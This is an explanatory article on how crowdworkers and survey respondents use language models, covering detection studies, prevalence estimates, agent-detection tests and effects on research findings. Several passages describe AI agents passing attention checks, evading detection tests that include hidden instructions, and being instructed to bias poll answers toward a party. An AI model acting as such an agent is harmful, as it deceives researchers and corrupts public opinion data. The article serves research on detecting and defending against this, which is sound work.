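# Language model use by crowdworkers and online survey respondents

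## The 2023 Mechanical Turk study and its repeat on Prolific

Crowdworkers are people who do small online jobs, paid per job, through marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Online panels are pools of people who have registered with a company to take paid surveys, and are called "opt-in" when anyone may join. Researchers, pollsters and AI developers buy answers from both groups on the assumption that a person produced each one. That assumption has become less safe since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Contamination is the presence of LLM-written or LLM-aided answers in data meant to record unaided people.

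Three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, were the first to measure LLM use by crowdworkers, in June 2023, using 46 short texts. A month later, they and three colleagues repeated the study on Prolific with a larger sample. In both studies, about a third of the texts, or somewhat more, appeared to be written by an LLM.

### Crowd work and the incentive to hurry

MTurk began as an internal Amazon tool for distributing work that was easy for people but hard to automate across a large network of workers. According to IEEE Spectrum, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, then decided to sell the method to other companies. The service opened in 2005 and took its name from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human chess master hidden inside. Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" because a customer sent a request to a computer and got back an answer, as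 if from an AI system, but a person had done the work.

Amazon called the customers requesters. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016) found 294 of them, including academics and businesses, in one week of postings in December 2015. Social scientists used the marketplace to recruit people for surveys and experiments. AI developers used it to get data labeled and to collect written training examples for models. On Amazon's page for the service, an engineering director at the Allen Institute for AI describes using it to build datasets that teach models common sense.

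The requester set the price of each task and could reject the work without paying, sometimes with no explanation, as Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) describes. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and put the median wage at about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum. These figures depend partly on how one counts unpaid time, such as time spent looking for tasks or doing work that requesters reject. But because the fee per task is fixed, a worker who halves the time doubles the hourly wage, so a tool that writes a paragraph in seconds is very useful to someone earning $2 an hour.

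### AI help, AI agents, bots and fraud

An AI-assisted response is one that a person gives with the help of an LLM. An AI-agent response comes from software that uses an LLM to read and answer the pages itself. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, treat the two as regions of a continuum with no clear cut-off. Towards one end, a participant might have an LLM translate the instructions, smooth the wording of an answer or suggest how to earn the most from the task. Towards the other, a program such as OpenAI's Operator completes the consent form and questionnaire with little or no supervision. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether a person checks the answer before it is submitted.

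*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) draws a further distinction between having an agent fill in a survey once a person has given it the link, which is fairly simple, and keeping one running inside a managed panel. The second is much harder because the agent needs an account, a plausible history and behaviour that does not trip the company's checks. The distinction affects how alarmed one should be, since showing that an agent can complete a survey is weak evidence that it can last in a panel.

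Both kinds of response are distinct from two older problems, scripted bots and human survey fraud. Scripted bots predate LLMs and are cruder and easier to catch, while human survey fraud involves no machine answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how these two problems were confused on MTurk. A 2022 paper had concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in its sample came from humans. To look for the supposed bots, Leib Litman, a cofounder of the participant-recruitment company CloudResearch, and his colleagues tested respondents with a record of bad data. They showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, or brinjal, and 96% gave the Indian names. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found people, often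 with little English, who were taking surveys for the money. Bad data alone is therefore poor evidence of what produced it, and measuring LLM use requires a more specific test.

### Forty-six summaries

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, built such a test around a single task. For a study published in 2019 on how information gets lost as it passes from person to person, Horta Ribeiro, West and Kristina Gligorić had paid MTurk workers to summarise 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. The task suited the new question because summarising a medical abstract is laborious for a person and easy for an LLM, so workers would be strongly tempted to use one. It also required human text, since a study of how people distort information makes no sense if a chatbot wrote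 the summaries. The old data also supplied answers to the same task from before ChatGPT existed, which have since become scarce.

Around 1 June 2023, the researchers posted a shortened version. Each worker read a text of about 400 words and wrote a summary of at least 100 words. The researchers paid $1 per summary, or $15 an hour at an estimated four minutes each, far above the usual MTurk wage. In the instructions, they asked for high quality and warned that they would inspect some summaries by hand, but they did not mention AI. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed two duplicates.

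The researchers then had to tell which summaries an LLM had written. General-purpose detectors did badly. GPTZero, a commercial one, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own classifier by adapting e5-base, a small language model. Its human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study. For the machine examples, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and had it write ten summaries of each abstract at each of two randomness settings, 320 in all. They suspected that many workers would prompt it this way, and the keystroke logs showed that workers often copied the instructions.

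The researchers tested the classifier on texts it had not seen in training. It classified 99% correctly when they split the summaries at random, and 97% when they held back all the texts for four of the abstracts so that familiarity with an article could not help. ChatGPT's summaries were evidently similar enough to recognise. But the test was an easy version of the problem, because every machine text in it came straight from ChatGPT. It included no summaries that a worker had drafted and ChatGPT had polished, or the reverse, so nobody knows how often the classifier would get those right.

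For each text the classifier produces a score, *z*, which converts to a probability that the text is synthetic:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The number of summaries counted as LLM-written depends on the probability cut-off. At a score of 0, or a probability of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries counted (46%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 61%). At a score of 4, or about 98%, 15 did (33%, interval 20% to 45%). The published range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs, which differ by only six summaries. The uncertainty is a good deal wider than this range, which is not a margin of error. Together, the two confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%, and they account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the classifier.

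Prevalence can mean the share of submissions or the share of workers. These can differ widely when a few people do most of the work, but here they are about the same because almost everyone wrote only one summary.

### The check against keystrokes

The classifier used only the finished text. The researchers also logged what workers typed, copied and pasted on the task page, which gave them a separate way to check the labels. Workers pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. They typed the other five directly into the box, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written.

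The researchers took this as a sign of a low false-positive rate, meaning that the classifier seldom mistakes human text for AI text. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still classify all five correctly about one time in twenty. The check also used the stricter cut-off, so it supports the 33% figure but provides little evidence about the 46% figure.

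Many workers pasted phrases or whole passages from the abstract they were supposed to summarise, so pasting alone doesn't show that a worker used an LLM. The researchers therefore measured the longest run of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. Pasting with little overlap seems to be better evidence of LLM use. In 13 summaries the overlap was below 10%, so most of the pasted text came from elsewhere, and the classifier labelled 10 of the 13 as synthetic. The other three might be LLM texts that the classifier missed, or summaries that workers wrote in another program.

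### The repeat on Prolific

On 3 July 2023 the same researchers, with three co-authors, ran the task on Prolific, a marketplace aimed at academic research. One of the new authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, David Rothschild, has advised it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues trained a new classifier on much more material: 724 human summaries from the 2019 study and 1,440 by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version (2025) reports on 161 workers and contains a second experiment, on ways of discouraging LLM use.

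This time the authors counted in three ways:

| Counting rule | Estimated LLM use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count every summary with a probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Adjust the probabilities to match observed accuracy, then average them | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Count as in the first row, then correct for the classifier's known error rates | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

The correction in the last row is simple algebra. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *a* of human texts and misses a share *b* of LLM texts, then

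observed share = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true share

and one solves for the true share. The three results agree closely, which is reassuring about the arithmetic but not about the classifier, since all three rest on it. The authors estimated *a* and *b* from their training data, where again every machine text was pure LLM output. A more independent comparison is the one with GPTZero, which flagged 28.5% of the same summaries.

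The copying check was more informative here than on MTurk, because only 53% of the Prolific summaries involved copy-pasting, against 89% in the earlier study. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries that involved copy-pasting as synthetic, compared with 9% of the rest. It had no information about copying, so this gap is hard to explain unless it was detecting some real language model use. The 9% could be workers who retyped a chatbot's answer from another window, or it could be error. If it was all error, and the classifier made errors at the same rate when workers did copy and paste, the true share of synthetic summaries would be about 27%, which is lower than the published estimates.

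At the same 50% cut-off, estimated LLM use was 33% among Prolific workers and 46% among MTurk workers. The intervals overlap and the two studies used different classifiers, so it is unclear whether Prolific workers used LLMs less.

### How far the figures reach

Both studies used the same task, which the researchers picked because LLMs do it well. Workers were probably more tempted to use an LLM for it than for most tasks, and a multiple-choice survey or an image-labelling job in the same month might have given a much lower figure. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledged this, though they also speculated that any writing task whose instructions work as a prompt would have the same problem. Some later accounts leave out this caveat. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* says that up to 46% of the marketplace's workers had been using AI to complete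 their tasks. That figure is based on 21 summaries of medical abstracts that were classified as LLM-written at the looser of two cut-offs.

The design also doesn't show how people used the LLM. One worker might have pasted in the abstract and submitted the output, while another wrote a draft in shaky English and asked for corrections, and the classifier could well give both the same label. For a study of how people summarise, the first summary would be useless, but the second may be acceptable. Neither worker would have broken a rule, since neither study had told people to avoid AI. The Prolific study cautions against equating LLM use with cheating, and raises the question of whether text that has been through a spellchecker counts as synthetic.

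The estimates are also dated. In June 2023, ChatGPT was about half a year old, and using it on one of these tasks generally meant copying text between windows. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicted "low temporal validity" for its estimates and offered them as a baseline, which is how they should be read now. Newer figures often concern a different practice. For example, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of respondents, depending on the platform, failed tests for AI agents.

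### The closure of Mechanical Turk

MTurk, the marketplace used in the first study, no longer exists. Amazon closed it to new customers on July 30, 2026, and said existing users would not notice the change. Within weeks the company decided to shut it down entirely, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give September 30, 2026 as the date it "permanently closed".

The only reason Amazon gave in its notice was an unspecified "assessment". It did not mention workers using AI, though The Next Web came close to connecting the decision with contamination. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, gave CNBC a different explanation, that MTurk had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it and workers left for competitors. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for much of the work of training models. Researchers can still repeat the July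 2023 study on Prolific to see what has changed, but they can no longer repeat the June 2023 study on MTurk.

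## How common the practice is: self-reports, audits and observed chat histories

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates of how often people use AI to answer online studies run from 0% to 35%. Most of these estimates come from a single study with one kind of task, and they rely on either self-reports or AI detectors. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about AI use and, separately, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to the studies they had completed. Two other teams planted tests for AI agents in surveys on several platforms in 2026. The results range from under 1% to 68%, but they conflict less than that range suggests because the researchers were counting different things.

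### Asking the workers

On July 28, 2026, Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, without screening them for AI use. They directly asked 504 of the workers whether they had ever used "ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study", and 11.3% said yes (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 14.3%).

People may not want to admit this to a researcher on the platform that pays them. The other 1,996 workers therefore took part in a list experiment, a method that lets people report something awkward without confessing to it. Each respondent reads a short list of statements and says only how many are true. Some respondents see three harmless statements, for example that their last study involved audio or video. Others see the same three plus the statement about AI. Since chance decides who sees which list, the harmless statements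 should add the same amount to the average count in both groups, and the AI statement should account for any difference:

estimated share = average count with the AI statement − average count without it

If the averages were 1.34 and 1.20, the difference of 0.14 would give an estimate of 14%. The researchers can't tell which individuals make up that 14%, except for the people who say all four statements are true (about 1% did). To get more data from the same sample, they gave everyone two lists and put the AI statement in only one, so that each person also served as a comparison for someone else. The resulting estimate was 14.2%, with an interval of 9.7% to 18.7%.

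The gap between 11.3% and 14.2% is not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that secrecy made people more candid. But the intervals are too wide to rule out several points of under-reporting. A list experiment also can't correct for forgetting, and someone who used a chatbot once in several hundred studies seems likely to forget it. Both figures probably underestimate how many workers have ever used AI. They don't measure cheating, since the question also covered studies that allowed AI.

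### Matching chat histories to submissions

For the second part of their work, Sehgal and colleagues recontacted 767 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study some months before. They asked for these people's Prolific records without mentioning that the earlier donation was the reason for the invitation. Of the 767, 425 sent their records, and 408 of those sets of records were usable. Together these 408 workers had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

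The researchers matched the two sets of records by time, looking for ChatGPT messages that a worker had sent between starting and finishing each submission. They found such messages for 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%. Many of these messages might have been unrelated to the study, so the researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check the exchanges for cases where ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer the study asked for. They did not count cases where ChatGPT had only polished the wording of a worker's own answer, a distinction that the 2023 classifiers could not make.

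By this standard, ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% (interval 0.7% to 1.3%). The lead author labelled a random 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand, and 88 of the labels matched the model's. The model's errors cannot have hidden much ChatGPT use in these records, because the figure would be only 1.76% even if every overlapping message had been a request for an answer.

Yet 68% of the same workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. The overall rate was still low because the workers had made about 1,750 submissions each, on average, and most used ChatGPT very rarely. Only 13.5% used it on at least 2% of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the submissions made with its help. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.4%.

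The 68% is also hard to reconcile with the self-reports. In a follow-up survey of 500 people from the self-report sample, 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of such users had used it on a study, at least 43% of all workers would have done so, which is three to four times the share who reported it. Forgetting and concealment could explain part of the gap. But the donors were experienced workers with many chances to use ChatGPT, and one misjudged exchange among 1,750 submissions was enough to put someone in the 68%. The true share for Prolific workers in general may well lie in between.

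The 1% is the more useful number for a researcher worried about data. The help was often partial, with 40% of the affected submissions containing a single exchange with ChatGPT. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved personal or subjective matters such as attitudes and preferences, where a chatbot's opinion is useless for studying people. The rate of affected submissions showed no detectable rise in more than three years, which is surprising given how much chatbots improved over that time.

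Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of unassisted ones. In 61 cases, the exchange with ChatGPT included study instructions that prohibited AI, and researchers approved all 60 of those with a recorded payment decision. These cases could be identified only because the ban appeared in the chat, so this small sample cannot show how often workers break such rules.

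The 1% estimate could be too high or too low. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users probably raises it, but it leaves out use of other chatbots, and 76.5% of the donors used at least one other chatbot more than once a month. Deleted conversations are presumably missing too. Still, unobserved use would have to be four times the observed use to bring the total to 5%.

Who volunteered may matter more. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the original study, 767 donated their chat histories, and someone who runs every survey through a chatbot has an obvious reason not to. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who didn't. That is reassuring about bias from the request for Prolific records, but not from the earlier request for chat histories. Because 21 people produced most of the assisted submissions, a few more like them would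 have raised the average considerably. The data also come from a single, fairly careful platform.

### Testing for agents on seven platforms

Chat histories work well for finding people who consult ChatGPT, but poorly for finding software that fills in the whole survey. Zhang and colleagues looked for such software with 12 tests built into one questionnaire. They first gave the questionnaire to 211 people in person, to be sure they were human, and to several AI agents, including the commercial products ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus.

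This step eliminated seven of the tests. More than 16% of the people failed some of them, so using those tests online would have wrongly counted many people as agents. Others caught almost no people or agents. The researchers kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of people failed and that more than 40% of commercial agents given simple instructions failed. One examines the rhythm and pattern of typing. Another asks for knowledge that a language model has and most people lack, and two contain instructions that software can read but people cannot see. The last is reCAPTCHA, a widely used tool that scores how automated a visitor's behaviour looks.

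Zhang and colleagues then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five:

| Where the respondents came from | Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
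| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

A low rate could also mean that better agents were going undetected, so the team invited outside experts to build some. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. An agent whose designer knew the tests fully and could practise against them evaded detection every time, but it took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues infer that undetected agents are probably uncommon, which seems right for now but could change if prices fall. The tests also caught only two-thirds of the runs in which a person helped the Atlas agent.

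### What a failed test means

The false-positive rate of about 2% weakens the case for reading the failure rates as the share of AI agents, as some readers have done. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write of "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms". They mention the false-positive rate but understate the problem it poses for this reading.

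Suppose that AI produces 1% of 10,000 responses, and that a test has a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%. The test will flag 98 of the 100 AI responses and about 238 of the 9,900 human ones. These 336 flagged responses make up 3.4% of the total, but only 29% of them came from AI. A researcher who read the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate AI use more than threefold. If the researcher deleted every flagged response, most of the deleted responses would be human.

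The remedy is the correction that Veselovsky and colleagues applied to their Prolific estimate, rearranged to give the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Correcting for the error rates above lowers the figure from 6% to 3.8% on Prolific and from 41% to 40% on MTurk. The correction is proportionally larger when few people fail. The 3.8% is uncertain because it is based on only 12 failures among 200 Prolific respondents and five among the 211 people tested in person. The difference between those two groups is not statistically significant, so the Prolific result is compatible with there being no agents in that sample.

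The formula also assumes that people at home fail the tests as rarely as people sitting with a research assistant, but they probably fail more often. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, online participants may look up answers or paste in text from elsewhere, and can then fail a test without using an agent. If they do, the true false-positive rate online is higher than 2.4%, and the corrected shares are too high. The overestimate could be large on MTurk, where the typing test alone flagged 37% of respondents and earlier investigators had found a good deal of organised human fraud.

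### Prolific's audit

A second audit found much lower rates. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Their main test looked for signs of an automated environment rather than judging the answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the test flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. The paper's abstract gives 11–16% for MTurk and at most 1% for every other platform.

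Even the flagged MTurk responses may not have come from AI agents. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that Gordon and colleagues ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that the flagged responses looked more like those of scripted bots. That is plausible, although a cheap or badly configured language model might also answer poorly.

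Prolific paid for this study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors, and the results are good for its business. Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist who showed in 2025 that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, told Retraction Watch that he had declined to collaborate on the study. He pointed to the company's financial stake and said nobody could verify the claims because Prolific had not made the tool available to outside researchers.

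Most public information about the tool's accuracy comes from Prolific. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a trial with five agents, each run 25 times, and 125 Prolific participants with the highest approval ratings. Prolific's engineers had designed one of the agents to avoid detection. The tool made no mistakes, but Prolific chose the agents and already trusted the participants.

Westwood's objection matters more for missed agents than for false positives. A tool that flags under 1% of 4,800 responses cannot be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of people, whoever built it. Its sensitivity to agents that Prolific did not think to try is less certain, and the low counts on most platforms depend on it. Zhang and colleagues provide some outside support, at least for Prolific, where their respondents failed at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of people tested in person.

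### Odd reaction times and a flooded survey

Researchers have also reported AI contamination from unusual data, without a validated test. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined reaction times from 39 Prolific participants who responded to an on-screen target after a cue to where it might appear. Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, vary more when they are slower on average, and resemble those on neighbouring trials. Several participants' reaction times lacked one or more of these features and looked more like simulated data, so the researchers suggested that these participants might be bots.

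Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar offline task and judged the concerns unfounded. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for one such task would not be worth the money. In a further letter, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team accepted that its markers could not establish the presence of bots. It maintained its general warning, citing videos in which bots made by prompting alone completed three common types of experiment. The dispute is now about whether bots could be in other datasets, and the 39 participants in this one do not help estimate how common they are.

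A podiatry survey in Western Australia is a more convincing case of contamination, although it is less certain what produced the answers. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team opened the survey in September 2025, promoted it partly through social media and expected about 60 responses. The survey received 32 in the first three weeks, and the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. Anyone who completed all three planned rounds would get an A$20 gift voucher, and the researchers had budgeted for 50 vouchers.

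The investigators suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Many took under five minutes, used American spelling or came from email addresses with random strings of characters, and sometimes ten in a row had the same formatting. Some suspicious responses even had local internet addresses and correct postcodes. Two investigators sorted the responses independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Even this careful sorting can't distinguish an AI agent from a script that submits chatbot text, or from a few people with many accounts.

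The audits of managed panels, where respondents need an account before seeing a survey, found nothing like this jump. *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, which concerns a patient survey in Ontario, also points to access, warning that open surveys will stay vulnerable without verified contact lists or some other check on participants. Results from surveys with public links, such as those posted on social media, are therefore a poor guide to what happens on Prolific, and vice versa.

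### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some figures count workers and others count submissions. The 68% of workers and the 1% of submissions describe the same people over the same three years. A high figure for how many workers "use AI" can therefore be correct even if those workers write nearly all of their answers themselves.

Rates of use also depend on the task. The 2023 studies estimated LLM use at 33–46% when workers were summarising medical text, whereas Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. If such summarising jobs made up 3% of workers' tasks, and workers used AI on a third of them and nowhere else, the overall rate would be 1%. This example is simplified, since half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers, but it shows how far an overall average can be from the rate for a single tempting task.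 Rilla and colleagues saw evidently LLM-mediated answers in up to 45% of submissions in their own lab's work. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) also treats the risk as varying with the setting, and puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to one third.

In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, rates of language model use differ by a factor of nearly seven across platforms, and the platform with the highest rate has since closed. An average across platforms would not accurately describe any of them.

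The methods don't all detect the same behaviour. Suppose a Prolific worker reads a survey, asks ChatGPT for one answer and pastes it into the box. Sehgal and colleagues would count the submission as AI-assisted. Zhang and colleagues' typing test might flag it as a possible agent, depending on how the worker pasted the text. The environment check in Gordon and colleagues' audit would presumably pass it, since a person was operating an ordinary browser. If the worker had asked Claude, the submission would have counted as unassisted in the matched chat histories.

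## Effects on survey findings and human-feedback data

How much contamination changes a result depends on how many answers it affects and how far those answers are from what people would have given unaided. For an average or a percentage,

measured value = (1 − *c*) × human value + *c* × AI value

where *c* is the contaminated share. The error is therefore *c* × (AI value − human value). Contamination of 20% does no harm to an average if the AI answers happen to have the same average as the human ones, while 1% can reverse a result that was almost tied.

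### Treatment effects

Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, examined three Prolific studies from mid-2025 with 928 participants. About 9% had submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, which suggests AI or some other outside source. The researchers then simulated what happens to an experiment when such people stay in the data. In one result, cited by Sehgal and colleagues, a treatment effect of 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) falls to 0.36 when 10% of participants use AI. The formula gives the same figure if the AI answers show no effect, for example because the chatbot never saw the treatment:

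0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36

The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.36 raises the number by 23%. Asher and colleagues put the increase at up to 30%, perhaps because AI users also widen the spread of scores. The participants they flagged outscored the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of participants were flagged, a gap of that size would raise the overall average by about 0.14 standard deviations. The same data could therefore overstate how well people do on a test and understate a treatment's effect on their scores.

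AI answers can also exaggerate an effect. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, gave an AI agent a well-known experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. In an earlier study of human respondents, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% on a democracy. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points instead of 9. If 10% of a sample answered like this agent, the measured gap would be 11.5 points.

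When asked, the agent guessed the direction of the researchers' hypothesis in more than 84% of trials. Westwood compares this to a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think a researcher wants. Another explanation is that the model's training data included discussion of this much-cited finding. In a second classic experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent added only 3 points to the effect, so the exaggeration varies a good deal between topics.

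In a 2026 letter, Westwood and Samuel Frederick reported an audit that used typing speed and pasting to identify AI use on one platform. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that a 4.4% rate of AI assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. If the inflation came only from mixing AI answers with human ones, the AI value would have to be 52 points above the human value, about twice the difference in the military-strike experiment. The projection therefore seems to describe a study unusually susceptible to AI use.

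Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter leaves out the questionnaire, the sampling plan and the analysis. They also saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had used established methods of limiting AI use before reporting their rate. Two of these critics have ties to Prolific, but readers can check the claim about the questionnaire against the letter itself.

If AI assistance affects 1% of answers, as it did across the Prolific submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined, an effect of 0.40 falls to 0.396, too small a change to notice. If it affects a third of answers, as in the 2023 summarising task, the effect falls to 0.27.

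The formula also assumes that contamination does not change the human answers. Rilla and colleagues note that people may change their behaviour because they expect AI in a study. For example, someone who suspects that the other player in an online bargaining game is a bot might offer less money. Deleting the AI responses afterwards would not correct this.

### Lost variety

LLM use can narrow the range of answers even when the average stays about right. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed about 800 Prolific participants. About 34% reported using an LLM to help answer open-ended questions, most often because they needed help expressing their thoughts. That is about three times the 11.3% who told Sehgal and colleagues, in an earlier study, that they had used AI on a Prolific study. Sehgal and colleagues had promised participants that admitting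 AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies, which may explain part of the gap.

The researchers also compared LLM text with human answers from three surveys that predated ChatGPT. The LLM text was more uniform and more positive about social groups. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes the human answers as more concrete and emotional, with more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A survey about prejudice needs to record that language. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, gives the example of a workplace survey in which employees use AI to answer questions about diversity, and the employer wrongly concludes that discrimination is not a problem.

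This comparison is between text written entirely by humans and text written entirely by LLMs, so it probably overstates the change in a real survey. Xu also distinguishes people who use an LLM to word their own opinion from people who borrow its account of what others think, and only the second group replaces a personal view with a typical one.

AI use can also create false differences between groups if some use it more than others. Participants who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups would express hostility towards a third group, but only 10% of AI answers do. If AI writes 5% of one group's answers and 20% of the other's, the survey will show 38.5% and 34%, a false difference of 4.5 percentage points.

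*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* similarly compares the Prolific summaries of medical abstracts that the classifier labelled as synthetic with those it labelled as human. The synthetic summaries were more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity against 27.1% for the human ones, and they kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40.1% against 31.2%). Keyword retention had closely tracked human judgements of quality in the 2019 study, so by that standard the synthetic summaries were better.

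The LLM-written summaries were also worse evidence about people, whom the 2019 study was meant to measure. If LLMs wrote a third of the summaries, measured keyword retention would be about 34%, and the researchers would conclude that people keep more keywords than they do. The gap in keyword retention also appeared when LLM use was identified through self-reports or other signs. The evidence that LLM-written summaries are more uniform is weaker, since a classifier trained on ChatGPT's summaries may select texts partly because they resemble one another.

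### Deliberate distortion of polls

Westwood was mainly concerned that someone could use an agent to falsify a survey. His agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. Telling it to favour the Republicans raised the Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38% to 97%, and telling it to favour the Democrats lowered that share to 1%. The party affiliations it reported hardly changed, so adjusting the sample for party would not remove the bias.

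Sean Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 biased responses would have changed which candidate led in each poll. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) repeats this figure and puts the cost at five cents a response.

The calculation that 10 to 52 fake responses could have reversed the lead in each of seven polls is correct, but it applies to any extra responses, whether or not AI wrote them. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is 16 responses, so 17 extra responses for the trailing candidate reverse it. The range of 10 to 52 corresponds to leads of about 0.6 to 3.3 points. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about 2.5 points on each candidate's share and about 5 points on the lead, so all seven polls were statistical ties with or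 without the fake responses. Adding them would have changed only which candidate was reported as ahead.

Bias across many polls would be more serious, because averaging reduces random error but does not remove errors that consistently favor one side. Westwood simulated an attacker who added fewer than 30 responses to each sample of 1,500 in five polls out of ten, which made a narrow lead in the average look like a tie. Thirty responses move the lead in one poll by about two points, so adding them to five polls moves the ten-poll average by about one.

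Getting those responses into a poll is harder. Rothschild and colleagues argue that passing a questionnaire is a much narrower achievement than surviving in a managed panel, where the company follows each account over time and looks for coordinated activity. The fake accounts would also have to be invited to the poll. If a company drew 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an attacker would need about 1,000 fake accounts to get 16 into the poll. Westwood himself makes a similar point, and thinks that polls that recruit by postal address are probably immune.

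Rothschild and colleagues have ties to Prolific, which is a reason for caution when they vouch for the defences of companies like it. But Zhang and colleagues, who tested seven platforms for agents, also concluded that the enrolment procedures of the platforms with low failure rates seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. However, the Association for Psychological Science reports that Leib Litman of CloudResearch found people buying and selling MTurk worker identities on Facebook. An attacker may therefore be able to buy an account history instead of building one, at least on a lax platform.

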